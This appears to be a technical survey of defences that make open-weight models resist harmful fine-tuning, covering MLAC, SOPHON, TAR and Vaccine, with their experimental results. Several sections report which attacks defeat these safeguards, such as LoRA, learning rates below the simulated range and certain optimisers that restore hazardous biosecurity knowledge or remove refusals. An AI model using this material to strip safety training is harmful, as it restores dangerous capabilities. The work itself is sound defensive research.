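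In a model with many weights, each direction has its own factor, so replacing every factor with 1 changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. A different learning rate can easily correct an overall error in size, but not an error in direction. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and η = 0.1, the true factors after 64 steps are 0.0012 and 0.94. The exact gradient therefore points almost entirely along the flat direction, where the defender's change would last, while the approximation overstates the steep direction. The approximation understates directions of negative curvature. With ηλ = −0.1, for example, the true factor after 64 steps is about 450.

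In the one-dimensional example, the two gradients have the same sign as long as ηλ is below 1. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, the attack still converges, but it jumps across the minimum at every step, so the gradients have opposite signs after an odd number of steps. If a network's Hessian stayed constant and all its curvatures were below 1/η, a small enough first-order update would still raise the attacked loss. Real Hessians change during the attack, so this is not guaranteed in practice.

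For a short attack with small steps, it is possible to see what the approximation keeps. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian at the start, the attacked loss is roughly L_h(θ) − Kη‖g‖², and the two gradients are

exact: g − 2KηHg

first-order: g − KηHg

Moving θ along g raises the harmful loss at the start, and moving it against Hg reduces the slope. The approximation thus keeps half of the incentive to reduce the slope. Nichol and colleagues find the same two-to-one ratio when each step uses a different batch of data. In that case, the second term in MAML increases the agreement between the gradients of different batches, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the others. The reversed objective decreases this agreement. The expansion holds only while Kη is small, which excludes most of the attacks that matter here.

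The approximation worked well in the setting for which Finn and colleagues proposed it. On MiniImagenet, a test of learning new image classes from a few examples, the first-order version scored 48.1% with one example per class and 63.2% with five, against 48.7% and 63.1% for the full method. It also sped up computation by roughly 33%. They suggest that networks of this type are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives are close to zero. This explanation is less reassuring for a 64-step attack, because small departures from 1 at each step compound. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the approximation's bias as irreducible, so averaging over more simulated attacks will not remove it.

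The main reason to accept the bias is that the first-order version uses much less memory. Software can compute the exact gradient by working back from the last attack step to the first, without writing out a Hessian, but it needs the weights and intermediate results of every step. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, 64 sets of weights alone would fill about a terabyte. The first-order version needs only the starting weights, the current attacked weights and a running total of gradients. Tamirisa and colleagues note that the usual implementation, which averages the losses from all K steps before computing a gradient, keeps K computation graphs in memory, so they add up the gradients one step at a time instead. Training still takes a long time because every outer update requires a new attack, and some later methods reuse old attack updates to reduce that time.

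### Task blocking and its two costs

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) applied the reversed idea to language models. Its co-authors include Chelsea Finn, the first author of the MAML paper. The goal, which they call task blocking, is to make fine-tuning the released model for a harmful task so difficult that an attacker would do just as well starting from random weights, while keeping the model useful for its intended tasks.

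They distinguish two costs. The data cost matters when harmful examples are scarce. With n examples D_n, the attacker's advantage from having the released weights θ is

E_data(n) = max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θ_r, D_n))

where θ_r are random weights, f is a fine-tuning procedure from those the attacker can afford to try, and M is performance on the harmful task. The compute cost matters when examples are plentiful, since even a random model may then learn the task eventually. For a target performance p, the advantage is

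E_compute(p) = C(θ_r, p) − C(θ, p)

where C is the computation needed to reach p, including any search over settings. A perfectly blocked model would bring both advantages down to zero or below. Henderson and colleagues tested only the data cost.

Random weights are a natural reference point because an attacker can always start from them. This sets a harder standard for some models than for others. A small classifier can learn a simple task from scratch with modest data, but a large language model with random weights learns almost nothing useful from a few thousand examples. A defence for such a model could fall far short of E_data ≤ 0 and still make an attack much harder.

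The defender must also know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues point out that collecting such data carries its own risks.

### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

The algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), divides a classifier into a body with weights θ, which turns text into features, and small output layers called heads. One head predicts the desired label. The simulated attacker has a second head, w, and a learning rate, α. Each round goes as follows.

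1. The defender samples an attack method, a batch of desired-task data, K harmful batches for the attack and one more harmful batch to evaluate it.
2. The attack starts from θ and w and takes K steps at learning rate α. It changes both the body and the head, and the algorithm keeps every intermediate pair (θ_k, w_k).
3. The defender computes the harmful loss of each pair on the evaluation batch and averages them. Call the average L̄_h.
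4. The defender updates the body to lower L_d − L̄_h. This preserves the desired task and makes the attack go badly along its whole course.
5. The attacker's starting head and learning rate move the opposite way, to lower L̄_h.
6. The desired-task head takes an ordinary training step.

Step 5 makes the simulated attacker stronger as the defence improves. If w and α stayed fixed, the body could learn to defeat one badly tuned attacker, and a real attacker could then recover the information with a better head or learning rate.

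The reversed loss creates a further problem when the harmful task has only two labels. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 has learned the task, since an attacker can swap its two answers and get a loss of 0.01. But its loss before the swap is 4.6, so the reversed loss rewards the defender for producing it. MLAC therefore calibrates the attacked model's outputs before computing the harmful loss. It applies the linear adjustment, with coefficients between −1 and 1, that makes the correct labels most probable, so the defender gains nothing by flipping the classifier's answers. The adjustment can also set all the outputs to zero, which amounts to guessing, so the calibrated loss cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. This gives the defender's objective an upper limit, which a plain reversed loss lacks.

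Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Predicting profession was the desired task and predicting gender the harmful one. The pronouns in the original texts reveal gender, and even a randomly initialised model exceeded 90% accuracy after ten examples. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", so that a pretrained model would have a larger advantage over a randomly initialised one for MLAC to remove.

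They ran MLAC for 50,000 outer steps on BERT-tiny, then attacked the resulting model by fine-tuning it on datasets of various sizes. For each dataset, the attacker tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers, and could use the whole evaluation set to pick the best. This favoured the attacker, who would not normally have so much data for tuning. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and subsets of the data.

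At every dataset size, the blocked model learned to predict gender about as well as a randomly initialised model trained on the same data. "Near-random" performance here means matching that model, not chance-level accuracy. The length of the simulated attack mattered a great deal. With 16 inner steps, the defence held against attackers who took up to 1,000 steps.

Ordinary adversarial censoring had no apparent effect after fine-tuning. This older method trains a head to predict gender from the features and changes the body so that the head fails, but never simulates an attack on the body. It is MLAC with K = 0 and no calibration, so the comparison is good evidence that the inner loop provided the resistance. Calibration seemed to help only slightly.

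The blocked model also kept its ability to predict professions. After fine-tuning on a few examples, it did better than the original BERT-tiny, as expected, because MLAC had already trained it on that task.

The experiment used BERT-tiny, which has two layers and about 4.4 million weights, roughly 1,800 times fewer than Llama-3-8B. It covered one harmful task with two possible answers, and the attackers' data came from the same collection as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues left larger models, related datasets and attacks with added modules to future work. They also acknowledge that an attacker could escape the blocked region by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of what the network learned in pretraining.

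### SOPHON

Deng and colleagues extended the approach to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. They too wanted fine-tuning for a restricted task to take at least as much effort as training from scratch.

SOPHON alternates between suppression and repair. In the suppression phase, it simulates 50-step attacks on the restricted data, using the Adam optimiser with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and several batch sizes. Some attacks keep the entire model and others start with a new final layer. After each attack step, SOPHON measures the attacked model's loss on separate restricted data. It then updates the starting weights using a weighted sum of these losses and the first-order approximation. The repair phase trains the model on its original task. By default, SOPHON makes one update of each kind and repeats this 800 times.

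Deng and colleagues could not simply reverse the usual classification loss. Its gradient on the scores is largest for improbable answers, so a defender who keeps raising the loss gets larger and larger updates. In their trials training became erratic or produced invalid numbers. They designed three replacements whose gradients shrink as suppression succeeds:

| Loss that the defender lowers | What it pushes the model towards | Gradient on the output |
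|---|---|---|
| Inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − p) | Probability p of the correct class near 0 | p, for the correct class's score |
| Divergence from uniform | Equal probability 1/C for all C classes | pᵢ − 1/C, for class i |
| Denial of service (diffusion models) | A noise prediction ε of zero | 2ε |

The first loss needs labels and blocks one classification. A defender could use it to stop a model from recognising race in photographs of faces while keeping the photographs usable for other tasks. The second loss needs no labels and blocks every classification of the restricted images. With only two classes, the first loss would also reward the flipped labels that MLAC's calibration guards against, whereas the second would not. Deng and colleagues report no instability in more than 200 training runs with the two classification losses. TAR, a later method for language models by Tamirisa and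 colleagues, also uses a different outer loss.

The main experiment used CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million weights. Deng and colleagues trained it on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, and tried to prevent its use on CIFAR-10, another ten-class set. SOPHON reduced accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attacker fine-tuned all the weights. An epoch is one pass through the attacker's data, or 250 updates at the default batch size.

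| Starting weights | Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Momentum optimiser, 20 epochs | 84.8% |
| Random weights | 20 epochs | 62.7% |
| SOPHON | Momentum optimiser, 20 epochs | 15.2% |
| SOPHON | Adadelta, 20 epochs | 56.4% |
| SOPHON | Adadelta, 50 epochs | 78.8% |
| SOPHON | Adam, 50 epochs | 75.6% |

Against the momentum optimiser, SOPHON kept the attacker's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing, even though the attack was 100 times longer than the simulated ones. Results were similar for four other classifiers, and no attacker exceeded 18% accuracy. An earlier kind of defence, non-transferable learning, lowers performance on the restricted task without simulating fine-tuning. The attacker brought a model with that defence back to 84.4% accuracy, which is consistent with the failure of ordinary censoring in the MLAC experiment.

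The diffusion model had been trained to generate the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, and the restricted task was to generate faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, its noise-prediction error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. Its error on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.478 to 0.500.

The last three rows of the table weaken the claim considerably. Adam and Adadelta, another adaptive optimiser, both gave the attacker an accuracy 10 to 13 percentage points higher than training from scratch did. By Deng and colleagues' definition this is a partial success for the attacker, though they stress that it took 40 to 50 epochs, about ten times as many as training from scratch. With Adagrad, a third adaptive optimiser, the final accuracy averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs, so the defence apparently worked in some runs and failed in others.

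Every simulated attack also used Adam, so Adam's success against the defence cannot be explained by its absence from training. The length of the attack is a more likely cause. The tests of other models and restricted tasks mostly used the weaker momentum optimiser for 20 epochs, so they may overstate the protection.

Deng and colleagues did not test language models and made only a preliminary check against LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues had to change both MLAC and SOPHON substantially before they could apply them to large language models.

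## TAR: keeping the attacker's loss high along a simulated attack

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the two-level approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), can protect either a restriction on hazardous knowledge or the model's refusal of harmful requests. They also adapted the two earlier methods, SOPHON and MLAC, to the same model. The original model scores about 68% on MMLU. It scored at most 27%, which is close to guessing, after training with their version of SOPHON, and between 36% and 49% with their version of MLAC.

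In TAR, the developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, then trains the model against simulated attacks so that the safeguard survives them. The results below come from the 2025 conference version, in which Tamirisa and colleagues corrected errors in their first release.

### The initial safeguard

The first safeguard only has to work on the model as released. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a method they call random mapping. It gives every token a fixed random vector r and trains the model so that, on restricted text, the hidden state for each token points along that token's vector in every layer:

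minimise over θ: 1 − |cos(h_θ(x), r(x))| + L_c(θ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the hidden state h_θ(x) and the vector r(x), averaged over restricted text, and L_c is the capability loss on harmless text. Because r(x) depends only on the token itself, the direction of a hidden state that points exactly along it carries no information about the surrounding words. This leaves the model with little information for predicting the next token.

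Random mapping reduced accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average, so most of the knowledge was still easy to recover. For refusals, TAR starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's existing refusal training.

### One round of adversarial training

The second phase repeats the following round 750 times for hazardous knowledge.

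1. The defender draws a simulated attack from a small set, along with a batch of restricted text that the attack does not use.
2. The attack fine-tunes all the weights for 64 steps on batches of 64 examples.
3. At regular intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, the defender computes the outer loss of the attacked model on the held-out batch and adds its gradient to a running total.
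4. The defender goes back to the weights from before the attack and computes the gradient of a retain loss on harmless text.
5. A single update combines the two gradients:

θ ← θ − η (λ g_TR + g_retain)

In this update, g_TR is the average gradient from step 3. The first-order approximation applies it directly to the starting weights. The factor λ sets how much resistance counts relative to ability. Tamirisa and colleagues used λ = 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and λ = 3 for chemical security.

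The retain loss adds a second term to the capability loss:

L_retain(θ) = L_c(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

The added term keeps the model's hidden states on harmless text close to those of a frozen reference model, which limits how much adversarial training disturbs the model's internal workings outside the restricted subject. In Tamirisa and colleagues' equation, the reference is the model after the initial safeguard, but in their pseudocode and in the description in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), it is the original model.

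For biosecurity, the set contains six simulated attacks, one for each combination of three data choices and two learning rates. Two of the data choices are collections of biology text. In the third, the attacker trains on harmless text first and switches to restricted text partway through. Tamirisa and colleagues reserve a fifth of the restricted text for the outer loss, because Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works worse when the inner and outer loops share batches. They also use the same held-out batch at every point along a path, so that differences between points come from the attack's progress rather than a change of text.

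TAR's training takes a lot of computation. Its 750 rounds contain 48,000 attack steps, 96 times as many as one of the 500-step attacks Tamirisa and colleagues later used to test the model. They trained on eight A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and had to move the outer loop's optimiser out of that memory whenever an attack ran. They list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation. But the developer has to do this training only once, while every attacker needs computation for their own attack.

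### Many attacks from one trajectory

A real attacker can stop at any step, so a defence that raised the loss only at step 64 could leave the model fully usable at step 20. The defender therefore needs to simulate attacks of many lengths. Simulating each length separately would waste compute, because the weights 20 steps into a 64-step attack are the same as those a 20-step attack would produce with the same data and settings.

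TAR treats those intermediate weights as the results of separate attacks. Measuring the outer loss at every fourth step of a 64-step run gives 16 attacks, from 4 to 64 steps long. Running them separately would take 544 steps instead of 64.

The saving reduces variety, because all 16 attacks in a round share the same data, learning rate and order of examples. They are therefore much less informative than 16 independent attacks. Variety has to come from the differences between rounds, which for biosecurity draw on a set of six attacks.

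### Why entropy works better than cross-entropy

MLAC's outer loop raises the attacker's own loss, the cross-entropy on harmful data. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this could make training diverge on a language model, as in Deng and colleagues' trials, so they capped the loss. Even with the cap, training raised the attacker's loss sharply over the first few steps of the simulated attack but left it low at later steps, so an attacker would recover well before step 64.

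They therefore chose to maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

TAR's outer loss is −H, where H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on restricted text, measured after the attack. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so H can't exceed log 128,256, or about 11.76, which it reaches when the model assigns every token the same probability. Training with this outer loss eventually kept the attacker's loss high along the entire simulated path. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the harmful loss at a high value, whereas the earlier objective had mainly raised its starting point.

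High entropy guarantees a high harmful loss. If the entropy at some position is at least 11, the attacker's target token has a probability of at most about 0.09 there, so its loss is at least 2.4. But a high loss doesn't guarantee high entropy, because a model that confidently predicts one wrong token has a very high loss and an entropy close to zero.

The gradients of the two losses suggest another reason for the difference. Suppose the attacked model gives the correct token probability p and divides the rest evenly among the other tokens. The table shows how strongly each loss responds to the correct token's score, and therefore how strongly the defender's update pushes against that score.

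| Probability p of the correct token after the attack | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.94 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

Cross-entropy gives the defender the largest gradient where the attack has failed, usually in its early steps, and a very small one where it has nearly succeeded. Entropy roughly reverses this pattern. This can only be part of the explanation, because a real model concentrates the remaining probability on a few plausible tokens, which makes the entropy gradients smaller.

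SOPHON's second loss, divergence from uniform, pushes the model toward the same even spread of probability. Tamirisa and colleagues used its other loss, inverse cross-entropy, when they adapted SOPHON, so their comparison does not show how well SOPHON would have worked on a language model with the loss most like their own.

To test whether the effect lasts beyond the simulated attack, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR-protected model on restricted biology text for 1,000 steps. For about the first 200 steps, the model's entropy stayed close to the maximum. The attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after step 200. When the model was protected with LLMU, an existing unlearning method, the same attack took under 20 steps to bring the loss down to a level at which the hazardous knowledge returns. When they changed the order of the attacker's data, the plateau in TAR's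 loss held for 500 steps, but the loss varied more after that.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity safeguard with 26 fine-tuning attacks and the other two with 24 each. They ran each attack three times, with different random seeds, for 500 steps each time. They compared TAR with four safeguards that do not simulate attacks: the unlearning methods LLMU and RMU, and two simple methods that make the model's predictions on restricted text either uncertain or wrong. Their MMLU results exclude subjects related to the restricted one.

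| Subject | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | Four other safeguards | 65.0–65.8% | 29.9–50.4% | 61.3–66.0% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | Four other safeguards | 66.8–67.6% | 27.5–50.0% | 44.3–47.5% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
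| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | Four other safeguards | 66.1–66.8% | 27.6–41.8% | 41.3–42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR is clearly the most resistant of these methods, but it also reduces general ability the most, lowering MMLU scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with one to two points for most of the others. Biosecurity is the most informative test because the undefended model is only about 20 points above chance in the other two subjects, which leaves an attacker less to regain.

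The average of 35.2% for biosecurity describes hardly any single attack. The results fall into two groups, with nothing between 30% and 43%.

| Attacks on the biosecurity safeguard | Number | WMDP accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights, mostly close to the simulated attacks | 18 | 24–30% |
| Adadelta, an optimiser absent from the simulation | 2 | 43–44% |
| A learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 2 | 52–53% |
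| A learning rate below the simulated range | 2 | 60–61% |
| LoRA | 2 | 62–68% |

Two of the 18 failed attacks used a large collection of hazardous biology text not used in TAR's training. Accuracy after these attacks was 24%, so the resistance evidently extended beyond TAR's own training examples. Changes of batch size and some changes of optimiser also made little difference.

But an attacker who tries several methods can keep the best result, which here was 68%, only 2.5 points below the undefended model. The biosecurity safeguard therefore fails the strict definition of tamper resistance at 500 steps. It meets Tamirisa and colleagues' looser definition, but the exceptions include LoRA, which takes little compute and which many attackers would probably try first. The worst cases were milder in the other two subjects, at 38% for chemical security and 36% for cybersecurity.

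The choice of attacks also affects how informative the averages are. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early in the project and added others that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This made the test harder than one with arbitrary attacks, but it also means that they improved TAR while seeing how it performed against some of the attacks in the final test.

### What a failed attack leaves behind

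When TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general ability is low too. Tamirisa and colleagues report this as a limitation and add that, in preliminary experiments, general ability after an attack stayed high for many of the other safeguards. They consider this drop in ability acceptable, since it is up to the attacker to keep the model useful.

A harmful loss of 7 is consistent with this, since it corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1% for each correct token, far too low for a model to write coherent text on the subject. In practice, TAR's protection of hazardous knowledge comes closer to self-destruction than to anchoring, although its objective covers only restricted text. A model that scores near 25% on WMDP after an attack may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions of any kind, so the score does not prove that the model has stayed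 ignorant of biology while remaining otherwise intact.

Either outcome stops that particular attack, so the difference matters less to the developer of an open-weight model than to users with harmless purposes, who may set off the same collapse by accident.

### Which parts produce the resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues removed or weakened parts of the biosecurity defence one at a time.

| Version | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
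|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, λ = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, λ = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Nearly all the resistance comes from the adversarial training. Without the initial safeguard, average accuracy after the attacks is almost the same, at 35.5%. The safeguard lowers accuracy before any attack. Without it, the released model would still answer 47.3% of the questions correctly. The attacks reduced that version's accuracy on average, even though most of them trained on restricted text, which is further evidence that they damaged the model.

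Maximising entropy on restricted text without simulating an attack is not enough either. One of the simple methods in the comparison did this and brought accuracy down to 33.2%, but the attacks then raised it to 65.8%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since that method also uses different training settings from TAR and has no random mapping, but the 30-point gap after the attacks is large. Henderson and colleagues similarly found that ordinary censoring failed where the same objective with an inner loop succeeded.

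The two values of λ show diminishing returns. At λ = 1, the finished model loses 4.8 points on MMLU, and its accuracy after the attacks is 21.7 points lower than with the initial safeguard alone. Raising λ to 4 lowers accuracy after the attacks by only another 4.7 points, while MMLU falls by another 7.8. Tamirisa and colleagues chose the higher value for their main results, so part of the ability loss in those results comes from choosing a small additional gain in resistance. A developer who cared more about ability could reasonably choose the lower one.

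Changing the initial safeguard may also preserve more general ability. Random mapping alone reduced MMLU to 59.7%, while RMU left it at 65.8% with a similar score on the biosecurity questions. Tamirisa and colleagues say that many existing methods could serve as the first phase. However, the second phase can recover some ability, since the model with λ = 1 did better on MMLU than the one with random mapping alone. This makes it hard to predict how much a milder first phase would help the final model.

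They also varied the length of the simulated attack, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and tested each version with a 1,000-step attack. With longer simulations, the attacker's loss plateaued at a higher level and dropped later. In all four versions, the plateau lasted longer than the simulated attack used in training. This supports the hope that a short inner loop can protect against longer attacks, and it suggests that developers can increase resistance by using more computation. But how long the defence lasts still depends on the length of the attack the developer simulated.

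### How far the defence depends on the simulated attacks

An earlier version of TAR did not simulate the attack that trains on harmless text before restricted text. Two 500-step attacks that combined these kinds of text brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7% on average. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the ones simulated in training, the same two attacks raised accuracy to only 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

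The two attacks themselves account for only about 2 of the 9.7 points of that wider improvement, so the other 24 attacks must also have become weaker, by about 8 points each on average. Adding one kind of simulated attack thus made the defence more robust in general. The test attacks used the two kinds of text in the opposite order from the simulated ones, so the model had not merely memorised a sequence.

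The 58.7% is just as informative, because the earlier version had already trained against attacks on restricted biology text, and mixing in some harmless text was enough to defeat it. A developer has to find and close such a gap before release. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses by adding the relevant attacks to the training set. This may work for LoRA and low learning rates, but each addition makes the training set larger, and attackers can still choose a different attack after the model is released.

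An attack of 500 steps at one of the simulated learning rates left accuracy near chance, while 500 steps at a tenth of the lower simulated rate raised it to about 60%. Rosati and colleagues' successful attacks on TAR also used learning rates below the simulated range. If the harmful loss were simply flat around the released weights, smaller steps would have made the attack slower. It seems that TAR prepares the model for steps of roughly the simulated size, which lead to the plateau or ruin the model, and that smaller steps can take a different route to low loss. LoRA attacks may get past TAR for a similar reason, since every simulated attack changed all the weights. No measurements of the loss landscape directly support either explanation.

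### Refusals

Uniformly random predictions are no use as a goal for refusals, because the model should answer a harmful request with a clear refusal even after an attack. For this case Tamirisa and colleagues use the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers:

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) − log(π(y_h)/π_ref(y_h))])

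Here y_r is a refusal, y_h is a harmful answer to the same request, π is the probability that the attacked model gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under the original model. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss is low when the ratio π/π_ref is higher for the refusal than for the harmful answer.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. During an attack, the harmful answer can become many times more probable without changing the loss, as long as the refusal's probability grows by the same factor. The objective therefore doesn't require the harmful loss to be flat, or even high, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge.

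Tamirisa and colleagues ran this version for 100 rounds with λ = 0.1, and describe these experiments as smaller in scale than those on hazardous knowledge. By the end, the model almost always preferred refusals at every point of the simulated 64-step attacks. They then fine-tuned the model for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to restore some of its conversational ability.

The test consisted of five attacks. Each made ten passes over 541 harmful conversations from a collection that TAR had not used, which took roughly 170 to 340 steps depending on the batch size. The harmful requests used to measure attack success came from HarmBench and included adversarial prompts meant to trick the model.

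| Model | MT-Bench before attack | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Representation rerouting trains the model to push its hidden states for harmful requests away from their usual directions. It gave by far the best protection before fine-tuning but the worst afterwards. Two further methods in the comparison, R2D2 and RepNoise, ended at 78.3% and 74.5%, but they used other base models, so the differences may have little to do with the defences.

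After the attack, the TAR model still complies with almost two thirds of harmful requests, a rate 8.6 percentage points lower than the undefended model's. Before the attack, its compliance rate is 16.7 points higher, and it scores 1.8 points lower out of 10 on MT-Bench. A developer would therefore give up a good deal of everyday safety and quality for limited protection against fine-tuning. The additional training on ordinary instructions may explain part of the higher rate before the attack, since Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues did not prioritise that rate, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard such as representation rerouting.

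The gap between near-perfect preferences in the simulation and 63.9% in the test has several possible causes. The test attacks were three to five times as long as the simulated ones and used different data. Preferring a given refusal to a given harmful answer is also easier than producing a refusal from scratch, as HarmBench requires. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It is much weaker evidence than the results on hazardous knowledge that simulating a 64-step attack protects against longer ones.

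### Harmless fine-tuning

Unlike SpecDef, TAR should still allow harmless fine-tuning. To check this, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two protected models on economics texts, with two passes over the data.

| Model | Economics questions in MMLU | WMDP questions in the restricted subject |
|---|---|---|
| TAR for biosecurity | 59.7% → 64.7% | 28.1% → 30.1% |
| TAR for chemical security | 58.6% → 62.8% | 28.4% → 27.5% |

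Both models learned from the texts, and neither regained much hazardous knowledge. Some of the improvement may only restore general ability that TAR had removed.

The economics training also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same low rate at which attacks on the biosecurity safeguard succeeded. The result shows that the models tolerate fine-tuning on an unrelated subject at that rate, but not that they would tolerate the higher rates at which TAR resists attacks. Fine-tuning on a subject closer to the restricted one could be harder. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users must keep restricted material out of their data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. A biologist who wanted to adapt the protected model to ordinary research papers would first have to find and remove such passages.

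## Keeping refusals stable under small changes to weights and activations

TAR runs a 64-step attack before every update of the starting weights. Another family of methods saves compute by replacing the attack with a single shift of limited size in the weights or activations. The developer finds the shift that most raises the safe-response loss, then trains the model to keep refusing despite it. In the basic version, each update takes two forward-backward passes and needs only harmful requests paired with refusals.

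### The worst shift within a radius

Let L_s be the safe-response loss, ε a change to the weights and ρ the greatest length that the change may have. The developer solves

minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_s(θ + ε)

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so these methods treat the loss as linear within the radius:

L_s(θ + ε) ≈ L_s(θ) + g_sᵀε

where g_s is the gradient of the safe-response loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g_sᵀε cannot exceed ρ‖g_s‖, and it reaches that value at

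ε* = ρ g_s / ‖g_s‖

The worst shift is therefore one step of length ρ straight up the gradient. The first pass computes g_s. The second computes the gradient at the shifted weights, which the developer applies to the original ones:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_s(θ + ε*)

This update ignores the fact that ε* itself depends on θ, a shortcut much like the first-order approximation in TAR.

The procedure is sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020 to make models perform better on data outside their training set. The defences apply it to the safe-response loss, L_s. Putting ε* into the linear approximation gives L_s(θ) + ρ‖g_s‖, so the method in effect penalises the slope of L_s. This flattens the safe-response loss but may leave the harmful loss steep.

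One gradient step can miss the shift within radius ρ that raises the safe-response loss most. After refusal training, g_s is close to zero, so the rise within the radius depends mostly on curvature. Suppose the loss is ½(x² + 0.01y²), the weights are (0.1, 10) and ρ is 0.5. The slopes along x and y are equal, so the one-step solution moves equally far along both and raises the loss by 0.13. A shift almost entirely along x would raise it by 0.18. Training against the one-step shift therefore does not guarantee safety everywhere within ρ.

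### Vaccine: shifting the activations

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) shift the model's activations instead of its weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples and measured how much the outputs of its attention layers shifted on the refusal examples used for alignment. The outputs shifted more when the mixture contained more harmful data. If a layer computes Wx and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output shifts by ΔW x. A developer who doesn't know ΔW can still train the model to withstand shifts in the output.

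Huang and colleagues think this drift causes the lost refusals, because drift and safe-response loss rise together at about the same point in the attack. But this correlation would probably appear whatever the mechanism, since fine-tuning can hardly change a model's answers without changing its activations.

For a model with n layers, the shift in the output e_l of layer l is

ε_l = ρ ∇_{e_l} L_s / ‖(∇_{e_1} L_s, …, ∇_{e_n} L_s)‖

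The denominator is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector, so ρ sets the length of the total shift across all layers. If a ρ of 2 were spread evenly over 32 layers and 100 tokens, each hidden state would move by only about 0.035. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine with Booster and scales each layer separately, which makes the total shift √32, or about 5.7, times as long for the same ρ. Values of ρ from different papers are therefore not comparable.

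In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then attacked it with LoRA for 4,000 steps on 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2, a sentiment-classification task. For 500 unseen harmful requests, the table shows the share of replies that a moderation model judged unsafe.

| Harmful share of the attack data | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine |
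|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine is better in every row, though its accuracy on SST2 is about one percentage point lower. Its advantage is 6.2 points when the data contains no harmful examples, but only 3.4 points when a fifth of the data is harmful. Much of the advantage may therefore come from safer behaviour after any fine-tuning, not from resistance to harmful data. Even before fine-tuning, 43.8% of the protected model's replies were unsafe.

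The effect of the radius is more informative. These results come from an attack with 10% harmful data, and the loss is measured on the refusal examples used for alignment.

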